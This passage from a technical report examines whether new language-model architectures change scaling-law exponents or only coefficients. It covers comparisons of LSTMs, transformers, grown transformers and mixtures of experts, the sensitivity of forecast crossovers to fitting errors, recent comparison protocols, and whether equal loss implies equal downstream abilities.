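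These fits have two weaknesses as evidence about new architectures. In most of them, Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance, which shows that 1/3 is compatible with the data but doesn't rule out nearby values. More importantly, all three families are ordinary transformers that differ in size, training text and settings. Their agreement is some evidence that exponents stay the same when those things change, but little evidence about what happens when another architecture replaces the transformer.

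The exponents may also vary within one architecture. Many older theories trace scaling laws to power laws in the data, such as the way word frequencies fall off from common to rare words. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random network that had no power laws in it. The loss still followed a power law, which supports Liu and Gore's claim that the data needn't supply one. But the exponents averaged 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, far from 1/3. When Barkeshli's team trained the same kind of transformer on increasingly simplified versions of real language, the data exponent stayed near 0.5 while the model-size exponent changed steadily.

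Liu and Gore expect to see their exponents only once a model's predictions have become sharply peaked, and they accept that the data may set the exponent earlier in training. One theory based on the statistics of language gives a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which they say agrees with early training.

### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested a complete change of architecture by training LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the losses, and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget from 10^16 FLOPs upward.

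The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. A transformer built roughly as it was in 2017 had an exponent of 0.089. Later refinements to the transformer therefore mostly changed the height of its curve, while the switch from LSTMs also changed the slope.

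The transformer was ahead at every size tested. If the two fitted lines are extended downward, they cross near 10^13 FLOPs, about a thousandth of the smallest budget used in the fits. So although the transformer has the steeper curve, the experiment doesn't show it starting worse at any budget a developer would care about.

### Transformers that grow during training

Chen and colleagues tested two modifications to the transformer at larger budgets, looking for changes in slope. The first, which they call a *boundary operator*, addresses a known weakness of deep transformers. The running representation gets larger as it passes through the layers, so each later layer's correction is a smaller fraction of the total. At a few points in the network, and with almost no extra computation, the operator rescales the representation to a standard size and adds back the output of an early block of layers.

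The second modification is *model growth*. Training starts with a shallower network, and partway through, the researchers copy its middle block of layers and insert the copies, which then train separately. The extra depth adds compute only in the later part of training, when it is presumably more useful.

They trained a series of models for each design, using about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs per model and no repeated text. The table shows how many times more compute a standard transformer needed to match each design's loss.

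| Change to the standard transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers only | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Adding layers alone changed only the height of the curve. The operator and growth each made the multiplier rise with scale. The fitted exponent was 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the grown one. The difference was similar on a second dataset, where the exponents were 0.1095 and 0.1146.

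A difference of 0.005 has little effect at first, but the effect grows with compute. On the second dataset the multiplier was 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs, and the fitted laws give 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs, about the budget of a large modern training run. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a forecast that ignored the new design would be about eight months late at that larger budget. With a constant multiplier of 1.6, it would be four months late.

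To test whether the law holds beyond the fitted range, Chen and colleagues trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters at eight times the largest fitted budget. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction, which they count as a match. This is good evidence for the grown model's own scaling law, but weaker evidence that the two slopes differ, because they didn't train a standard transformer at the same budget. Their multiplier of 1.8 at that budget comes from the fitted curves and corresponds to a gap of only 6 or 7 percent in reducible loss. If the reducible loss there is around 1 nat, the gap between the architectures is only about twice the prediction error.

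### Do the two sides mean the same architectures?

Liu and Gore's exponents apply to a class of models that share certain mechanisms, and LSTMs are mostly outside that class. The argument about training time should carry over, because an LSTM language model also ends in softmax. But the argument about depth relies on the way transformer layers average out their errors, so it gives no reason to expect the same exponent from an LSTM.

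The LSTMs in Gundlach's experiment also had one layer at every size and grew only in width, while the transformers grew in both width and depth. In Liu and Gore's formula, if a transformer's depth is fixed, its depth term c_ℓ/ℓ stays constant however wide it becomes. That constant raises the loss floor, so subtracting only the usual floor makes the curve look too flat. Something similar may have happened with the LSTMs. However, when Gundlach's team tried two layers, the loss was higher at every size and the exponent was lower. That suggests extra depth wouldn't have helped, although they didn't test an LSTM whose depth increased with its size.

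Chen and colleagues found that how a model is enlarged can determine whether a new architecture changes the slope of the scaling curve or only its height. When they held depth fixed and increased only the width, the boundary operator's advantage became a constant factor. The exponent therefore depends on both the architecture and the method of enlarging it, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same architecture if they enlarge it differently.

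Changes to the transformer itself allow a more direct comparison of the two sides. Liu and Gore expect looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, to keep the usual exponents. Chen's results on looping itself are consistent with this. Using separate weights for each pass instead of sharing them gave a multiplier of 1.08 at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.06 at 10^20, so the disadvantage of sharing was roughly constant. Liu and Gore also expect mixtures of experts to change only the coefficients. This is less clear, because Chen's team cite earlier work in which the advantage of these models over ordinary transformers grows with compute budget.

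The boundary operator is the hardest result for the fixed-exponent view to explain, because it is a small change to an ordinary transformer but its advantage grew with scale. Liu and Gore predict that the exponents stay the same if the underlying mechanisms do. An operator that makes deep layers contribute more could change how errors average across layers, in which case the result wouldn't contradict their prediction. But if every observed change in slope counts as a change of mechanism, no architecture's results could contradict the theory. Fitting the depth term separately for transformers with and without the operator would help. If the loss still fell as 1/ℓ in both, the growing advantage would be a real problem for the theory.

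Even the standard transformers in these two experiments had exponents of 0.093 and 0.111, well below the predicted 0.167. Liu and Gore's law is supposed to hold only for large, well-trained models, and its fits exclude undertrained runs. Gundlach's models in particular may have been too small for it to apply. The differences in slope could then be temporary and shrink at larger budgets. Neither experiment used large enough budgets to rule this out.

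The fixed-exponent side allows that some architectures could have a steeper curve. Liu expects better scaling to come from new architectures, and works through some hypothetical ones. If layers did different jobs in sequence instead of averaging, a model might not need more depth as it grew, and the compute exponent could rise from 1/6 to 1/5. If the output step could first narrow the choice to a group of likely tokens, training might converge much faster, with an exponent of at best 1/3. Both changes together would give 1/2. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute with an exponent of 1/6, and would take only 4 times with 1/2. The two sides therefore disagree about how large an architectural change has to be to affect the slope. Chen's results suggest that a fairly small one can be enough.

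### How much the assumed floor matters

As with Kaplan's law, the exponent researchers report depends heavily on the floor they subtract. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained transformers with up to 2.6 billion parameters to compare optimizers. With AdamW, a standard optimizer, the compute exponent was 0.044 when they assumed no floor and 0.065 when they fitted one, at about 0.99 nats. For the same architecture, a more flexible formula with two power laws gave exponents of 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale.

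The next table collects compute exponents for ordinary transformers.

| Fit | Floor (nats) | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues, no floor | 0 | 0.044 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, fitted floor | about 0.99 | 0.065 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, modern transformer | 1.9 | 0.093 |
| Hoffmann's original fit | 1.69 | 0.155 |
| Later refit of Hoffmann's data | 1.82 | 0.178 |

The largest exponent is four times the smallest, a much bigger difference than either experiment found between architectures. Some of the spread comes from differences in text, tokenizers and ranges of model size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that even counting the embedding parameters tends to raise the fitted exponent for model size. A forecaster therefore can't learn anything about two architectures by comparing their exponents from different papers.

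Comparisons within one study are safer, because the researchers subtract the same floor from both curves. Gundlach and colleagues tried floors from 1.6 to 2.2 nats and found that the exponents changed relatively little. The multiplier is safer still, because calculating it within the measured range requires no floor. A badly chosen floor therefore can't explain why Chen's multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55, and is unlikely to explain the rise from 7.9 to 29.

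LSTMs could still have a higher floor than transformers, which would also make the multiplier rise with scale. Gundlach's team fitted a floor for each architecture and got about 1.9 nats for all of them. But according to their fitted law, even the largest transformer finished about 2 nats above its floor, so the floor estimates are imprecise. This matters for long extrapolations because unequal exponents make the multiplier grow steadily as a power of compute, while unequal floors eventually make it infinite, since the old architecture can't reach the new one's loss with any amount of compute.

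### Could poor tuning explain the difference?

If the settings for the older architecture get worse as its models grow, its curve flattens and the new architecture appears to have the better exponent. Chen and colleagues saw this happen. The best learning rate falls as models grow, and it fell fastest for the standard transformer. When they kept the small-model settings at every size, the new designs showed larger gains over the standard transformer than with properly scaled learning rates.

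For the multipliers in their main results, they fitted a separate learning-rate rule for each design, which removes most of this problem. Also scaling two other settings changed the standard transformer's efficiency by at most about 3 percent. The grown model's multiplier rose by 19 percent over the same range of budgets, so poor tuning of the standard transformer is unlikely to explain that rise.

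The optimizer may also affect the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, got exponents for model size of 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with a more sophisticated method. They used a simple regression model and leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models. Results from language models are mixed. Gundlach's team found little difference in slope between two common optimizers. Ferbach's team designed an optimizer whose advantage over AdamW grew with scale. Chen's team found that the advantage of Muon, a recent optimizer, over Adam shrank when width and depth grew together. If a developer introduces a new architecture and a new optimizer at the same time, a steeper curve could come from either.

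Poor tuning is a more serious possibility for the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate but took most other settings from a 2017 study. They removed the dropout that study recommended, and this lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. For the true multiplier to be constant at 7.9, better settings would have to lower the larger LSTMs' loss by another 0.2 to 0.3 nats, less than half the gain from removing dropout, without helping the smaller ones. The LSTM may also have been handicapped because its learning signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use up to 128. Gundlach's team acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, and note that the field took years to find good settings for transformers.

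Other evidence supports the result from Gundlach's team, who cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs. Chen's team cite Kaplan and colleagues for a similar finding about model size in language, which they attribute to the transformer's better use of long passages. The difference in slope is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds over a long forecast. If the transformer's compute increases 100,000-fold, Gundlach's exponents imply that its multiplier over the LSTM grows by a factor of 87. That factor falls to 21 if the gap between the exponents is a quarter smaller, and rises to 485 if it is a quarter larger.

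## Can small training runs predict where two architectures cross?

If two architectures have different exponents, their curves meet at some budget, and a developer would like to know where before paying for a large run. In principle a few small runs of each design are enough. Let the two architectures share a floor E and a reference budget C₀, and give the old one coefficient A₁ and exponent γ₁ and the new one A₂ and γ₂. At the crossover C* their losses are equal, so the floors cancel and A₁(C*/C₀)^(−γ₁) = A₂(C*/C₀)^(−γ₂). Moving the powers of C* to one side leaves (C*/C₀)^(γ₂−γ₁) = A₂/A₁, and therefore

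C*/C₀ = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(γ₂−γ₁))

The formula divides by the difference between the exponents, which is usually small. Suppose C₀ is 10^18 FLOPs and the new architecture's coefficient is 20 percent higher, so it starts out worse. With an exponent advantage of 0.03, the crossover is near 4.4×10^20 FLOPs. With an advantage of 0.02, it is near 9.1×10^21, about 21 times as much compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the second crossover comes about two years after the first.

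The table extends the example to smaller advantages. The last column shows how far the crossover moves if the ratio of the two coefficients is off by 2 percent.

| Exponent advantage | Crossover (FLOPs) | Effect of a 2 percent error in A₂/A₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.4×10^20 | factor of 1.9 |
| 0.02 | 9.1×10^21 | factor of 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 8.3×10^25 | factor of 7 |
| 0.005 | 6.9×10^33 | factor of 52 |

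Whether small runs can distinguish an exponent advantage of 0.03 from one of 0.02 depends on the range of budgets they cover. At 10^19 FLOPs, the new design's reducible loss would be 12 percent higher than the old design's if the advantage is 0.03, and 15 percent higher if it is 0.02. At 10^20, the gaps would be 4.5 and 9.4 percent, which are much easier to tell apart.

The predicted crossing also depends on whether the two designs have the same loss floor. Suppose both exponents are 0.178 and the reducible losses at the reference budget are 1.0 nat for the old design and 1.2 nats for the new one. If the floors are equal, the curves never cross. If the new design's floor is 0.05 nats lower, they cross at about 2,400 times the reference budget, and if it is 0.10 nats lower, they cross at about 49 times. Estimates of the floor from the same Chinchilla data differed by 0.13 nats, so a difference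 of 0.05 nats is too small to measure reliably from small runs.

### A crossover that came early

In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) of Google DeepMind tested this kind of forecast by training past the crossover. Xiao compared a standard transformer recipe with one that made three changes. The modified recipe used wider feed-forward layers with a gated activation function, quadrupled the weight decay, and divided the gradient by its root-mean-square size before the optimizer used it. In small tests, these changes lowered the loss and made training less sensitive to the learning rate.

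Xiao fitted a power law with a floor to five runs each of the package and the standard recipe, the largest at 4×10^19 FLOPs. The fitted curves predicted that the package would lose its lead at 4 to 5×10^21 FLOPs. When Xiao trained larger models, the package lost its lead at 2 to 3×10^20 FLOPs, which is 13 to 25 times less compute than predicted and only five to eight times the largest budget in the fits. Losses departed from the fitted curves at about 3×10^20 FLOPs for the package and about 10^21 for the standard recipe.

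Most of these changes were to the training recipe, and only the activation function and the width of the feed-forward layers are part of the architecture. The calculation would go wrong in the same way for two architectures, because it uses only the two fitted curves, whatever made them differ. New architectures also need new training settings, and a rule for choosing those settings can work well in small models but badly in large ones, which bends the curve somewhere beyond the fitted range. Xiao could not explain this crossover, but suspected that the learning-rate rule, which came from a search on the standard recipe, might need adjusting once the gradient was normalized.

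Xiao trained one series of models with a constant learning rate and another with a rate that fell as the models got wider. Up to a width of 1,024, the losses were nearly identical and showed almost no sign of what happened at larger widths, where the second series did better by a steadily growing margin.

The other comparison was between muP, a method for carrying settings over from small models to wider ones, and a rule that reduced weight decay along with the learning rate. With a constant weight decay, as its inventors recommended, muP did better than the rule at small scale but worse at large scale. Xiao attributes this to muP's assumption that every model trains for the same number of steps, whereas compute-optimal training gets longer as models grow.

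OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and Chen's for a grown transformer did much better, but each predicted the loss of only one design. A crossover depends on the small difference between two predictions. When the two designs' exponents differ by 0.02, a 6 percent error in the ratio of their reducible losses moves the predicted crossover 20-fold.

### The mixture-of-experts forecasts

A mixture-of-experts transformer replaces some or all of its feed-forward layers with sets of parallel ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. The total number of parameters can therefore be far larger than the number active on any one token. By 2022 it was clear that this helped at moderate sizes, and DeepMind researchers tried to forecast whether it would keep helping. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models,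 with up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. Leaving aside a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

log L = a·log N + b·log R + c·log N·log R + d

where N is the number of active parameters, R is the number of experts and the logarithms are to base 10. The benefit of adding experts depends on b + c·log N. They found b to be negative, so experts lower the loss, and c to be positive, so the benefit shrinks as the model grows. It reaches zero at N = 10^(−b/c). This cutoff was 937 billion active parameters for the best routing method and about 85 billion for the other two. Above it, the law implied, an ordinary "dense" transformer would do at least as well.

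The cutoff is as sensitive to small changes in the fitted values as the crossovers in the table above. For the best method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. Any c from 0.0086 to 0.0094 rounds to 0.009, and with b fixed, that range puts the cutoff anywhere from about 300 billion to 3.6 trillion parameters. The cutoff was also a long extrapolation. Clark and colleagues recommended experts for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters, and relied on the fitted law to conclude that the benefit would last beyond 900 billion.

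The more serious problem was that every model trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. A model with 937 billion active parameters would have had 0.14 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Adding experts mainly adds parameters, and extra parameters help less when a model has had too little training. Clark's team warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on the number of tokens and should rise with longer training.

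Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite forecast by letting two things vary. One was the length of training, from 16 to 130 billion tokens. The other was the size of the experts. Earlier designs usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. Krajewski's team split experts into as many as 16 smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which keeps the number of active parameters the same but allows finer matching of experts to tokens. They ran more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and fitted

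L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is now the total number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and G is the number of pieces into which they split each standard expert. (Here γ describes the gain from smaller experts and isn't the compute exponent.) With model size, training length and expert size all chosen to suit the budget, a mixture trained with 10^20 FLOPs matched a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much. By 10^25 FLOPs the fitted multiplier was above 40.

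They argue that the earlier forecast resulted from fixing training length and expert size. This explains the predicted shrinking of the mixture's advantage better than the predicted reversal. At 130 billion training tokens and with standard-sized experts, their fitted law predicts that the mixture's lead over a dense model with equal active parameters shrinks from about 0.40 nats at 10 million active parameters to about 0.27 at a trillion, but never disappears. The predicted reversal also came partly from the shape of Clark's formula, which guarantees a cutoff at some model size whenever c is positive. Tay's experiment, in which the Switch mixture of experts lost its early lead over the standard transformer, also kept training length fixed.

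Later work mostly supports the second forecast. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, and Clark's is the only one without a term for the amount of data. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) also links the diminishing returns to fixed datasets. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes joint laws for mixtures and dense transformers, under which mixtures can perform better even with the same memory limit or the same total number of parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-grained mixtures with more than 50 billion parameters matched or exceeded dense scaling at comparable or lower active compute.

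It is less certain that the advantage keeps growing. The largest model in Krajewski and colleagues' experiments had roughly 86 million active parameters, so no run can have used much more than 7×10^19 FLOPs. The figure for 10^25 FLOPs therefore extrapolates more than 100,000-fold. If we ignore the effect of expert size, their coefficients imply compute exponents of about 0.065 for mixture-of-experts models and 0.063 for dense transformers. A small error in either exponent could mean that the multiplier shrinks as compute increases. The size of the multiplier is also disputed, since Gundlach's team put it at 2.

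The ranking is much more certain than the trend. If the multiplier is 20 at 10^20 FLOPs, swapping those two exponents would still leave the mixture ahead at any compute budget a developer could reach.

### How researchers compare architectures now

Two protocols from late 2026 try to avoid these mistakes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe a public platform for testing changes to language-model architectures, which they released in November. A test on it goes as follows:

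1. The contributor posts the proposed change, the reasons for it, the baseline and the plan for testing it. The final record includes failed trials as well as successful ones.
2. Both designs train on the same text with the same tokenizer, at five budgets: 10^18, 3×10^18, 10^19, 3×10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs.
3. At each budget the contributor looks for the new design's lowest loss, using one of three levels of tuning.
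4. The contributor fits a scaling law to each design. The new one counts as an improvement if its compute-optimal curve lies on the frontier, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for the compute.
5. Models with about 1 billion parameters then train on about 150 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion tokens of long documents, to check that the gain survives longer training and carries over to benchmark tasks.

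The levels of tuning need very different amounts of compute. The first needs the least. It trains one model per budget and takes the model's size, training length, learning rate and batch size from the baseline. The second tries four to six model sizes per budget but keeps the baseline's learning rate and batch size. The third also searches over learning rates and batch sizes for every model size. With the suggested grid of 16 combinations, the third level takes 320 to 480 runs, compared with 5 for the first.

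The ArchSpace team suggest reusing the baseline's settings when the two designs are similar. That is sensible for small changes, but similarity is hard to judge in advance. Chen's modified transformer was a fairly small change, yet it needed its own settings. If a new design fails the test that uses the least compute, the settings may be the cause.

Another rule requires contributors to wait until the learning rate has finished decaying before they compare models. In the longer runs, models with low learning rates were ahead for most of training, but one with a higher rate overtook them during the final decay.

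The other protocol comes from particle physics, also called high-energy physics (HEP). *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) concerns transformers that identify which kind of particle produced a jet, a spray of debris from a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. The protocol fixes only one resource, such as training compute, GPU-hours or the number of distinct training examples. Each design uses whatever model size, shape, training length and settings suit it best. The ranking may depend on which resource is fixed, because a design that needs less arithmetic can still run slowly on real hardware.

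The recipe replaces most of the tuning with prediction. The physicists first scale the network's initial weights and learning rates so that the best learning rate doesn't change with width and changes only slightly, in a known way, with depth. At a single reference size, they measure how the best learning rate and batch size change with training length, and fit formulas to the results. Next they find the best ratio of width to depth at each size. Finally they train a grid of model sizes and dataset sizes with the predicted settings, and plot the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. This curve is the frontier, and they compare designs by comparing their frontiers.

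They tune each design separately, and their results support doing so. They compared a model trained only to classify jets with a multi-task model that also learned four related tasks. At the reference point, the multi-task model's best learning rate was about twice the other model's, and it fell more slowly as training got longer. The multi-task model also did best with more parameters and less data at a given budget, so comparing the two at equal size would have been misleading. On its own frontier, it had the lower classification loss throughout the range tested.

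Tuning and more data also changed the recommended split of compute between model size and training data. An earlier study of the same physics task found that model size should grow with compute as C^0.10. The new recipe gives exponents between 0.49 and 0.55, close to Hoffmann's result for language.

The demonstrations compare training tasks and inputs rather than architectures, so the protocol hasn't yet been tried on a crossover between two architectures. Richer inputs lowered the loss but barely changed the exponent, except with the poorest set of inputs, where the model was already close to its loss floor.

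### How far the fitted curves can be trusted

The ArchSpace team checked their laws by training four models with more compute than the largest budget used in the fit. The biggest used 9.8×10^20 FLOPs. The predicted losses were off by 0.32 percent on average and by 0.49 percent at worst, which is very good for a forecast at about ten times the fitted compute.

The fit isn't good enough to locate a crossover between the paper's two baselines, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3. Both are hybrids with three layers of a different type for each layer of full attention. In Qwen3.5 those three layers carry a running memory, and in OLMo3 their attention is limited to nearby text. The table gives each design's best measured loss at every budget, and OLMo3's loss minus Qwen3.5's, both as measured and as calculated from the fitted laws.

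| Budget (FLOPs) | Qwen3.5 loss | OLMo3 loss | Measured gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.474 | 3.517 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| 3×10^18 | 3.255 | 3.298 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| 10^19 | 3.035 | 3.084 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| 3×10^19 | 2.877 | 2.908 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 10^20 | 2.713 | 2.747 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 10^21 | – | – | – | 0.002 |

The fitted laws predict that OLMo3 will nearly catch up with Qwen3.5 by 10^21 FLOPs, but the larger runs suggest that the crossover is further off. In those runs, Qwen3.5's loss was slightly lower than predicted and OLMo3's was slightly higher, by 0.008 and 0.012 nats in the largest run of each. If those errors also applied at 10^21 FLOPs, Qwen3.5 would still be ahead by about 0.022 nats.

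The compute multiplier shows no sign of a crossover either. At all five budgets, OLMo3 needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute as Qwen3.5 to reach the same loss, based on interpolation between the measured losses, and this ratio has no clear trend. The loss gap narrows mainly because both curves flatten as compute grows. The measured losses are noisy because each series includes only a few model sizes, but the apparent crossover is probably an artifact of the fits.

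The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. The ArchSpace team raise the sum of the model-size and data terms in Hoffmann's formula to a further power, so that improvements in size and data reinforce each other. This cut the average error on the best runs from 0.48 to 0.13 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 0.62 to 0.11 percent for OLMo3. Hoffmann's formula fitted worst at the smallest and largest budgets, and the poor fit at the largest matters for forecasting because extrapolations start there.

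The laws are also less reliable away from the compute-optimal path. Qwen3.5 trained on about 130 tokens per parameter in the second stage, compared with about 10 for models of that size in the first. The law overestimated the loss in every run, by about 1 percent on average, and the best learning rate was about 3.6 times the predicted one. Commercial models often train well past the compute-optimal length, so a ranking of architectures on the compute-optimal frontier may not apply to them.

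Small training runs can also give the wrong exponent. In the physics experiments, the loss at first fell mainly because the models saw more data, and model size hardly mattered. The lasting slope appeared only after a few hundred million jets, so fits to smaller datasets could be wrong even though they looked like good power laws.

The middle of a scaling curve doesn't show where its floor is. *How to scale your HEP ML models* includes an artificial problem whose true floor is 0.0100. Fitting the frontier gave 0.0101, but this required runs that had nearly reached the floor. Fitting a formula to all the runs at once gave 0.011. Language models are much further from their floors, so we can't yet predict crossovers that depend on a difference in floors.

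The ArchSpace errors roughly indicate how accurate the best current methods are. An error of about 0.01 nats in each curve can add up to 0.02 nats in the gap between them, which is the 2 percent error in the first table if the reducible loss is around 1 nat. When the exponents differ by 0.03, a forecast crossover is then uncertain by a factor of about 2 in either direction, which is still useful. When they differ by 0.005, as Chen's standard and grown transformers did, the factor is about 50. Both factors assume that the errors stay this small. The ArchSpace tests support that assumption only up to about ten times the fitted compute, and Xiao's curves failed before that point.

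Training runs at five compute budgets up to 10^20 FLOPs can support a forecast up to about 10^21 FLOPs, provided that each architecture has been tuned separately and their scaling exponents clearly differ. A large modern training run uses about 10^25 FLOPs. At that scale, small runs can support a ranking only when one architecture is far ahead, as mixtures of experts are if Krajewski's estimate is roughly right.

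When two designs are closer in performance, training each once at a larger budget will probably help more than refining the small-scale fits. Training both at 10^21 FLOPs uses 2×10^21 FLOPs in total. A full search over settings for just one design, with four to six model sizes, 16 combinations of settings per size and 10^20 FLOPs per run, uses three to five times as much.

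## Does the same loss mean the same abilities in a different architecture?

An ability forecast usually takes two steps: a scaling law predicts the loss, and a second curve converts that loss into accuracy on a task. Forecasters fit the second curve to smaller models whose loss and accuracy they have already measured. It is usually logistic, or S-shaped:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the accuracy of random guessing, a + b is the highest accuracy the curve allows, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises.

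Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options, so that b is 0.25, and let a be 0.75 and k be 10 per nat. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. When the loss is 0.4 nats above L₀, the same error changes it by only a quarter of a point. Models in that flat region all score close to chance, so their scores provide very little information about the loss at which accuracy will rise.

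When the architecture changes, forecasters need to fit a new curve for predicting loss from compute. If the old curve for predicting accuracy from loss still holds, they can reuse it, and a compute multiplier measured on loss also applies to abilities. If it doesn't hold, two designs with the same loss can have different abilities, and the amount of compute at which one design overtakes the other may be different for loss than for abilities.

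### Evidence that the mapping carries over

The most direct test compares transformers with Mamba, a *state-space model*, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from published models and from models of both kinds trained for the study, with roughly 400 million parameters. It plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on standard question-answering tasks, counting only the tokens of the correct answer. The curve shifted a lot when the training text changed, but hardly at all when the architecture changed and the text and tokenizer stayed the same.

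The table gives their results for the larger pair of models after about 8 billion tokens. The general figure averages five collections of text, and the task figure averages five tasks.

| Training text | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
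| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Transformer | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Mamba's loss on general text was almost the same whether it was trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4, but its task loss differed by 0.87. Architectures trained on the same text differed by at most 0.16, or 0.18 for a smaller pair of models.

A gap of 0.16 is small compared with the effect of data, but it isn't negligible. The Mamba and transformer models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that dataset. On a set of easy science questions, Mamba had the lower loss (5.27 versus 5.73), while on text from the Pile, the transformer did (3.89 versus 4.02). So whether two architectures have the same loss depends on the text used to measure it.

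Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubt that other architectures would change the relationship much, since their sample includes the main designs in use, but their tests leave room for exceptions. They measured loss on the right answer rather than accuracy, and Mamba never beat chance on one of the tasks they plotted. The longest context length they tested (how much text a model handles at once) was about 3,000 tokens. They also cite a study by Saunshi and colleagues in which making a model deeper during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy. Chen's grown transformers gain depth in a similar way, so their advantage in loss may not match their advantage on tasks.

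An older line of evidence uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for a few underlying dimensions that could account for them. The first dimension, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. Within a family, a model's score on the first dimension rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope varied by family, from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for Meta's OPT models to 0.58 for its CodeLlama models.

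On this view, model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into a shared set of capabilities, and those capabilities determine performance on harder tasks in the same way for every family. Ruan and colleagues used this relationship to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. If it held for every architecture, a forecaster could test a new design on a few benchmarks that take little compute to run and predict its performance on harder tasks from the results.

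But the twelve families whose compute trends they plotted are all transformers, so the agreement among them is weak evidence about other architectures, as is the agreement among Liu and Gore's three families. The three dimensions can also account for only the abilities that the eight benchmarks measure. These benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so an architecture that handles long documents poorly could score normally on all of them.

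### The mapping often fails without a new architecture

Before blaming an architecture for a failed forecast, we need to know how often the second step fails anyway. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks. On 18 of them, the 39 percent mentioned earlier, performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, larger models did worse, improvement reversed direction, results were too noisy to fit, there was no trend, or performance stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

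The count makes the mapping from loss to abilities look a little less reliable than it is. Lourie and his co-authors looked for a relationship that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation. A task with a sudden rise in performance fails that test, even if a logistic curve describes the results well afterward. This is only partly reassuring for forecasters, because the curve is hard to fit until some models' scores have begun to rise.

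They also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison. The earlier study had trained models on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models reached good performance at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. These models differed in training text, but the same reversal could happen between two architectures if one is relatively better at code. Tay's comparison of twelve designs had already shown mismatches between pretraining loss and task results.

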